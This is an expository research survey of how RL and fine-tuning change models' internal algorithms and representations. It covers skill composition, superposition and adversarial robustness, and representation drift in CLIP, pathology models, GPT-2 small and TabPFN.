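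These results are good evidence that the base models could already carry out many of the steps, but weaker evidence that RL left the algorithm unchanged. A rule for when to check a result has to depend on something the model has computed so far. If the base model didn't use that quantity to decide when to check, learning to do so changes the algorithm, as with backtracking. Steering also failed to recover 40% to 50% of the gain on MATH500 in the larger RL models, so much of their gain remains unexplained.

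The low figures for distillation are harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned, but the results fit two other findings. Yue and colleagues saw distilled models go beyond their base model at large k. And in R1-Distill-8B, where Venhoff and colleagues' steering recovered nothing overall, Ward and colleagues found a signal that the base model doesn't use.

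### Stronger and more widely spread signals after RL

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied edges in four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters. Every starting model had already been through SFT, so three pairs show the effect of adding RL and one shows the effect of adding DPO.

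They scored each edge with a gradient-based method like the one used on Pythia's arithmetic, but estimated how much the loss would change if they removed its contribution instead of swapping it for one from another prompt. The loss here measures how well the model predicts its own written solution. They call the average size of the scores *activation intensity*, although a score can rise because the signal is larger or because the loss is more sensitive to it.

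On MATH, another set of maths problems, RL increased the intensity in all three pairs, by between 4% and 24% in nearly every setting. RL also usually spread the importance more evenly over the edges. In the DPO pair, the intensity rose or fell by no more than 4%. However, on a second dataset, one RL model's intensity fell slightly in three of four settings, and by one measure of how much a few edges dominate, the importance also became more spread out in the DPO model.

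This is mechanistic evidence, but it fits several explanations. Higher scores could come from stronger old signals. A wider spread could come from new paths or from extra components that do old jobs, as some of the added heads in Goat seem to. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the problems that only the RL model could solve, where a new procedure would be most likely to appear. Someone would have to test what information the changed edges carry, as with those in Pythia's arithmetic.

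### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a more controlled test by teaching a model each skill themselves before asking it to combine them. Each skill was a function with a meaningless name that changes a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it. The researchers first taught the model each function with its definition in the prompt, then hid the definitions. A blog post of the same title about the study (2025) gives an example in which the model has to predict the result of func_2(func_16("tiheass"), 3). The model must remember what both functions do, apply func_16 first and pass the result to func_2.

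RL taught the model to combine functions when the training problems used two functions, but not when they used only one. Training on two-function problems raised accuracy on unseen three-function problems from near zero to 30%, and on four-function problems to 15%. Training the model to reproduce its own correct solutions to the two-function problems didn't produce these gains. The skill learned through RL also transferred to Countdown, the task of reaching a target number, if the model already had the basic skills for that task.

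A model that chained the functions and applied each one correctly 90% of the time would get 73% of three-function problems right. The starting model's near-zero accuracy suggests that it wasn't chaining them, or not reliably. The results after RL are about what chaining would give if each step were right 67% of the time on three-function problems (0.67³ ≈ 0.30) and 62% of the time on four-function problems (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15).

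On problems with one or two functions, the blog post's pass@k curves show the starting model catching up with the RL model as k grows, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With three or more functions, the RL model stays clearly ahead even at large k. Some of the disagreement about RL may therefore come from testing it on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

Later studies disagree about whether RL alone can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems that chain several calculations, each using the previous result. RL on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the earlier SFT had included some two-calculation chains. Without them, RL made no difference, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026)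 reports a similar finding for chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%, even with twice the training budget. SFT on compositions raised it to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

These results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve. The other two studies started on longer chains, where a model with no practice composing would rarely earn a reward, much like Qwen on the factory puzzles. RL may be able to build on a composition that the model occasionally produces, but have trouble finding one it never produces.

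RL doesn't always strengthen a behavior that the model already shows occasionally, at least when the reward is for something else. Gupta and Gupta used SFT to make a model give the answer from the prompt more often during RL, but RL still added almost nothing to its tendency to follow the prompt.

There is more agreement that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL often scored above 69% on individual maths skills but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks.

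Practice on short combinations seems to help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after RL on joined pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added more complicated ways of connecting them, such as passing two results to a third function. RL after SFT improved accuracy on combinations that appeared in neither stage of training.

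How the parts of a solution fit together also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by structure. RL models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They kept having trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because the model has to write a before working out what to subtract from it. The models did solve problems with more numbers, and with structures they hadn't seen in training, so they weren't just repeating whole solutions.

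### Whether a composition is a new algorithm

A model that composes two functions for the first time, passing g(x) to f, runs a new algorithm even if it could already compute each function. This is a smaller change than learning a new way to compute f, and it may be what people mean when they say that RL only recombines old skills.

A model that composes functions after RL may have been able to do so before. If the starting model composes two functions correctly in 1% of samples, RL that raises this to 90% has strengthened an existing algorithm. Yuan and colleagues' two-function results seem to fit this case, because the starting model matches the RL-trained model when given enough samples. RL more plausibly taught something new on their longer problems, but even there the change may be smaller than the scores suggest. A model that works from the innermost function outwards repeats the same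 step however many functions there are. If the starting model sometimes followed that rule for two functions, RL may have extended it to three and four.

The composition and factory-puzzle results are all behavioural, so they can't settle this question. But part of it is easy to test because the model writes out its working. A researcher could stop the model after it writes g(x), replace that string with a different one, and let it continue. If the final answer changes to f of the new string, the model is using what it wrote. The researcher could then give the same edited text to the model from before RL. If that model also finishes correctly, it could already do the second step, and RL taught it to write the first step and continue. Patching the heads that compute f in both models would show whether RL changed how that step works internally.

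## How better-organised representations let one algorithm handle more inputs

A model can improve at a task without learning new steps or new ways to combine them if the signals its existing steps use become easier to tell apart. This could be how sharper position and value signals helped Goat find the right object more often than Llama. It would also explain how a model could handle longer lists or messier sentences with the same algorithm.

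### One rule with more room for error

Suppose a component has to distinguish two cases, such as "the object is in the first box" and "the object is in the second box". It computes a single number from the residual stream and chooses the second case if the number is above zero. On average, the number is −d in the first case and +d in the second. The rest of the prompt disturbs it by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The component is then right with probability

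accuracy = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If d and σ are both 1, the accuracy is 84%. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that d becomes 2, the accuracy rises to 98%. If the prompts then get messier and σ also doubles, the accuracy falls back to 84%. The component still only checks whether the number is above zero, but it now reaches that accuracy with twice the disturbance.

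The same arithmetic applies to longer lists. Suppose a model represents seven box positions as evenly spaced points on a line and picks the point nearest to the signal it receives. If half the gap between neighbouring points is twice the standard deviation of the noise in that signal, the model picks the right box 95% of the time in the middle of the list. With 12 boxes on a line of the same length, the gaps shrink and accuracy in the middle drops to 72%. Doubling the line's length would raise it to 97%. The first and last boxes have only one neighbour each, so the model confuses them less often. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the positional signals of real models.

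The ratio d/σ matters, not d alone, so a bigger signal isn't always better. If fine-tuning multiplies every activation by ten, it also multiplies the noise already in the signal, so the model gains protection only against noise that enters later. Chhabra and colleagues' training greatly widened GPT-2 small's average gap between the right and wrong names, but judging whether the model could also handle messier sentences requires knowing how much the gap varied between sentences before and after training.

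The cases also have to move apart along the direction that the component reads, so better results from a newly trained probe wouldn't be enough. A good test for Goat would be to measure d/σ through the value fetchers' own query weights, in both models, on lists of different lengths.

### More features than dimensions

Some of the noise comes from how a model stores information. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be at right angles to each other. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some of the features' directions must overlap. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and the cosine between their directions is 0.1, a component that reads along the first direction gets x₁ + 0.1x₂, where 0.1x₂ is interference from the second feature.

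A model can tolerate some interference as long as few features are active at once. Suppose the directions are random and 32 other features are active, each with strength 1. In 768 dimensions, the interference then has a standard deviation σ of about √(32/768) = 0.20. A component that detects whether its feature is on (1) or off (0), with the boundary halfway between them (d = 0.5), is right 99% of the time. With 128 other features active, σ rises to 0.41 and accuracy falls to 89%.

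Interference does more damage when an attacker exploits it. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the one being read by 0.1, and each changes by 0.05. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by 0.05. If an attacker makes them all push the reading in the same direction, they shift it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is enough to reach the boundary. An input altered slightly to make a model fail is called an adversarial example.

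*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that had to compress artificial features, and found that their vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper drew only tentative conclusions about real models, because adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and robustness in both directions. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training reduces superposition, so it remains open whether reducing superposition would make that network more robust.

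Even the second effect may not be general. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. It finds that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for a network of that size, but that on simple tasks the network can use more features afterwards.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports the claim that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. The strongest control in this line of research, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives a network enough dimensions for every class to have its own direction, which also increases the network's capacity. According to the survey, it is still unresolved whether anyone can reduce overlap in a network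 of fixed size and make it more robust without losing performance.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests instead that a network may become robust because it stops using fragile features, and that lower interference may only be a side effect. Networks often rely on these non-robust features, which predict the answer on clean data but can fail after a small disturbance. In toy models, adversarial training led networks to drop them. With fewer features to represent, the networks needed less overlap.

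If a model reads the same features with less interference, it computes the same quantities more accurately. But if it stops using some features, it derives its answer from different quantities, so at least part of the algorithm has changed.

### Training GPT-2 small against disturbances

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests how adversarial training affects a language model's representations and circuits. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also wrote *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*

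Elimadi gave copies of the pretrained GPT-2 small further training on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy had ordinary next-token training. Six others had adversarial training, with the loss

L = (1 − α)L_clean + αL_adv

L_clean is the ordinary loss. L_adv is the loss after an automatic attack has shifted the input tokens' vectors, in ten small steps, to raise the loss as much as it can. The main comparison uses the copy that resisted attacks best. It was trained with α = 0.5 and an attack that could move each token's vector by up to a tenth of the average vector's length.

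| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss added by an attack (nats) | 1.642 | 0.362 |
| Accuracy on the name task | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Score on the later-year task | 0.671 | 0.442 |
| SAE features active on name prompts | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Edges needed for 70% faithfulness | 512 | 1,000 |
| Edges needed for 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges needed for 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
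| Edges needed for 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges needed for 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is computed with natural logarithms. An attack that adds 1.642 nats to the loss divides the typical probability of the correct next token by 5.2. In the robust model, the attack divides it by only 1.4.

The robust model's activations were also simpler. An SAE trained on them had 26% fewer features active at the names and the final word, and reconstructed the activations with 2.65% less error. Both differences held for three SAEs trained from different random starting points. The robust model's activations also varied along fewer directions, according to a measure that doesn't use an SAE. These results fit the idea that adversarial training reduces superposition, but Elimadi didn't measure how much the features overlap, or how far apart the two names' representations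 are relative to the noise.

The circuit results are harder to interpret. The robust model needed about a quarter as many edges to reach 90% faithfulness and an eighth as many to reach 95%. However, Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, each roughly double the last, so the true fraction at 95% could be between a sixteenth and a quarter. The underlying faithfulness scores also differ less than the edge counts suggest.

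| Edges kept | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Simpler activations didn't reliably come with a smaller circuit. With 1,000 edges, the two models' circuits differ in faithfulness by only four percentage points. The ordinary model's score then hardly rises until 16,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in the number of edges needed to reach the same score. The robust model's score passes 95% at 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% at 4,000. With 512 edges or fewer, the ordinary model's circuit usually scores higher.

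The advantage at high faithfulness held in several other models. Three more adversarially trained models passed Elimadi's checks, and all needed 1,000 to 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different web text, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. But these comparisons involve only two ordinary models, and Elimadi searched for each circuit once, on one set of 200 prompts.

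Elimadi did not test whether the algorithm stayed the same. The study compares the circuits' sizes but doesn't report how many edges they share or what their heads do. The robust model might run the name algorithm from *Interpretability in the Wild* with fewer side paths, or it might find the name in another way. To find out, one could run each model's top 1,000 edges in the other, then swap the S-Inhibition signals in both and see whether the answers change in the same way. Senthil Kumar's experiments showed that circuit size can't replace such tests.

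The robustness measurements also come from attacks on general web text. Elimadi reports accuracy on the name task only for clean prompts, so the study doesn't show that the smaller circuit tolerates more disturbance.

### Sorting tissue by disease instead of hospital

It is easier to see representations being reorganised in image models. Pathology models turn scanned images of tissue into vectors, and researchers train small classifiers on these vectors for tasks such as detecting cancer. But laboratories use different scanners and stains, so the vectors often reflect which laboratory an image came from as well as what it shows.

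Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten of these models to make them less sensitive to such differences. They examined one model, Phikon-v2, using lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres. They clustered the vectors automatically and measured how well the clusters matched each label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

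| Phikon-v2's clusters compared with | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical centre | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Cancer or normal tissue | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The fine-tuning data included no images from the five centres, so the model must have learned something more general than how to ignore the scanners used for that data.

Clusters reflect the largest differences between vectors, while a classifier can also use smaller ones. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 may have represented cancer in a direction where the vectors differed less than they did between hospitals. Results on another set of tissue images suggest something similar. A method that labels an image by its nearest neighbours, and so depends on overall distances, improved from 74.0% to 77.7% after fine-tuning. A trained linear classifier, which can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, improved only from 79.3% to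 80.7%. Much of the useful information was evidently present before fine-tuning, which made it more prominent.

Averaged across all ten models, an index that is higher when an image's nearest neighbours share its biology rather than its hospital rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Practical tasks improved less. The average score on whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. An older model, Phikon, still grouped the Dutch images mostly by hospital, with an index of 0.24.

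Adversarial attacks also did less damage to every model after fine-tuning, with the average falling from 35.3 to 26.2 on the benchmark's scale. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. This is true of the overall rankings but not of H0-mini, which improved on attacks but got slightly worse on the benchmark's other five measures. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned models, so independent tests would be useful.

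This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make one kind of difference in the data less prominent and another more prominent. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the later classifiers are trained from scratch for each model, unlike the fixed component in the earlier example, and the researchers compared the models' final vectors without tracing how the layers computed them.

### When fine-tuning narrows tolerance

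Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Training optimises a model for the fine-tuning data and may disturb features it needs for other data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features move. CLIP, an OpenAI model, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. It can classify a picture by finding the description, such as "a photo of a fire truck", whose vector is closest to the picture's. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, and on four related sets not used for fine-tuning.

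| | ImageNet | New photos | Unusual photos | Art and other renditions | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 71.7% | 44.5% | 71.3% | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on change | 82.8% | 73.9% | 52.4% | 78.6% | 53.1% |

Fine-tuning made CLIP much better at new photos like those in ImageNet, but worse at unusual photos and art. The average over the four extra sets fell only from 59.5% to 59.1%, so a single robustness score would not show most of these changes.

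Morelli and colleagues compared the arrangement of the image vectors before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and overall size, the similarity was 0.40. An SAE trained on the original model could not reconstruct the fine-tuned model's vectors, and only 19% of the features active in the original were still active.

Another of their tests resembles the earlier example with the fixed component. They classified the fine-tuned model's image vectors with the original model's text vectors, on four more sets of pictures. Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.1%, because fine-tuning had moved the image vectors and the original text vectors no longer matched them as well.

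The penalty in the last row of the table adds λ‖r − r₀‖² to the training loss, where r is the new vector for an image and r₀ is the original model's vector for it. This kept the arrangement almost identical, yet ImageNet accuracy rose by 14.5 points, slightly more than without the penalty. A large gain in accuracy evidently doesn't require a large change in the final representation.

Morelli and colleagues also designed a more selective penalty, which lets existing SAE features get stronger or weaker but discourages features that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning with this penalty, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate ship feature had become stronger and the model classified the image correctly. This looks like strengthening, although the features' labels are only interpretations.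 The selective penalty averaged 64.6% on the four related sets, compared with 64.5% for the simple penalty, so its main advantage is that researchers can see what changed.

Drift is also less closely tied to lost robustness than these results suggest, since a model can apparently lose many of the features an SAE identifies and stay about as robust. Another method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. It kept only 43% of the original features, compared with 67% for the simple penalty, but scored an average of 64.4% on the same four sets.

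### Weak cues and deliberate attacks

A fine-tuned model that handles unfamiliar pictures well may still be easier to attack. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers in seven ways, including full fine-tuning, LoRA and training only the final classification layer, and tested the models repeatedly during training.

On Caltech256, a set of photos of everyday objects, several of the methods reached about 90% accuracy on clean images within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. This rise and fall occurred generally, but it was gentler on simple tasks, such as telling apart ten familiar kinds of object, than on hard ones, such as distinguishing 200 species of bird.

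They attribute the decline to non-robust features. A simple model, based on earlier work they cite, shows how such features can be useful and fragile at once. Suppose a classifier averages n weak cues. Each points towards the right answer by an average amount η, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The averaged noise is 1/√n, so

accuracy = Φ(η√n)

With n cues, η must be 2.33/√n to reach 99% accuracy, which is 0.233 for 100 cues but only 0.0233 for 10,000. In the 10,000-cue case, doubling the random noise in every cue lowers accuracy to 88%. An attacker who shifts every cue by 0.0233 against the right answer lowers it to 50%, and doubling that shift lowers it to 1%. The classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise but only a very small coordinated shift.

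The model makes the explanation plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't look inside the networks to check which features they used. Their calculation also doesn't support their claim that full fine-tuning leads to weaker cues. It assumes that each updated weight reads a new cue, but in their set-up the updated weights read the same cues again, so updating all of them would double the score without changing accuracy.

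Robustness to unfamiliar data followed a different pattern. The researchers trained models on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the other styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Its peak averaged 73% for full fine-tuning and 61% for training only the final layer. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that changing more of a model makes it worse on unfamiliar data. "Robustness" here covers at least two properties, and training can improve one while damaging the other.

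### Similar activations with different features

Fine-tuning clearly rearranged CLIP's representations, but a language model's representations can look almost unchanged even when important details differ. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. Chopra compared the activations from before and after training, first directly and then by the features that SAEs trained on the starting model found in them. The table gives the cosine similarity at layer 22 of 26.

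| Training task | Activations | SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools (only 50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In earlier layers, the activations changed even less and the features stayed closer to the originals.

A high cosine similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning preserved the distinctions the model relies on. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part of length 10 that is the same for every prompt and a perpendicular part of length 2 that distinguishes one prompt from another. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with one of the same length that is perpendicular to both original parts, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 100/104, or about 0.96.

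The drop in the SAE columns is also hard to interpret. An SAE feature switches on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in an activation can turn one feature off and another on. Fine-tuning may also have just rotated some features' directions. Chopra interprets the drop as semantic drift, but didn't test whether the changed features affect the models' answers or whether the models became more or less robust. The results are best read as a reason to be cautious about both measures.

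Fine-tuning may also fail to repair a poorly organised representation. TabPFN is a transformer that reads some labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested it on artificial tables whose rows formed shapes such as circles, spheres and knots. They made the shapes harder to recognise and tracked how TabPFN's representations of the rows split into groups from layer to layer.

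Predictions were worse when there was more splitting. The correlation between splitting and the average error in the model's predicted probabilities was 0.92 in 45 runs with a distorted circle and 0.51 in 180 smaller runs with six shapes. These correlations don't show that splitting causes the errors, because harder tables cause more of both. For one of the knots, more splitting went with fewer wrong answers.

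The researchers then tried a small amount of fine-tuning, but none of their three main measures of error improved significantly (p = 0.56 to 0.79). At the hardest level, the fine-tuned model became more confident but no more accurate. In the earlier formula, raising confidence without improving d/σ makes the model more confident in its wrong answers without correcting them. The researchers suggest that the limit lies in what TabPFN learned in pretraining or in how it represents difficult shapes. They may be right, but such a small test can't rule out that more training would work.

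### What decides whether tolerance grows

How much of a given change a model can tolerate depends on how far its score is from the boundary and how much the change moves the score. Training data can affect how much the score moves. If the data contain the same tissue from different scanners with the same label, a model that reacts to the scanner makes avoidable mistakes, and training can reduce the reaction. If every image comes from one scanner, nothing in the data penalises dependence on it. If cancer images mostly come from one scanner and normal images from another, training rewards the dependence. Training rewarded the shortcut that some counting models learned in the same way.

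Adding more varied data helps only if the variation leaves the right answer the same. Elimadi's results on the later-year task may show what happens when it doesn't. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest. The original GPT-2 small scored 0.706, and the model with ordinary further training scored 0.671. Among the adversarially trained models, the score fell from 0.609 to 0.442 as resistance to attack increased, possibly because the input vectors for numbers such as 17 and 18 are close together. Training a model to ignore small changes in those vectors could make it harder for the model to tell which year it is reading. The vectors for two names may be further apart, which would explain why performance on the name task hardly fell.

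A penalty on change protects what a model already does well, so its value depends on how well the model performs before fine-tuning. On photos from wildlife cameras in new locations, the original CLIP scored 11.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 35.6, fine-tuning with the simple penalty to 34.7, and fine-tuning with the more selective penalty to 38.1. Holding every representation in place may hinder fine-tuning when there is little worth preserving, but these differences are small, and the 38.1 score varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

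The choice of weights to train matters too, but no choice is best for every task. Li and colleagues scored each method by how well it balanced clean accuracy and resistance to attack. Training only the bias terms (constants added at each layer) did best on the two simplest tasks, while Compacter, which adds small trainable modules inside the network, did best on the harder ones. Full fine-tuning was below average on most tasks. Resistance to attack peaks before clean accuracy does, so stopping training early can also help preserve it.

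None of this fully explains Goat, because no one deliberately varied the wording of box prompts during its arithmetic training. But long sums require a model to fetch digits from the right positions, so arithmetic training might sharpen position signals in general. If so, Goat should be better than Llama at other tasks that depend on position and lose accuracy more slowly as lists get longer. Researchers could test both predictions without training either model further.
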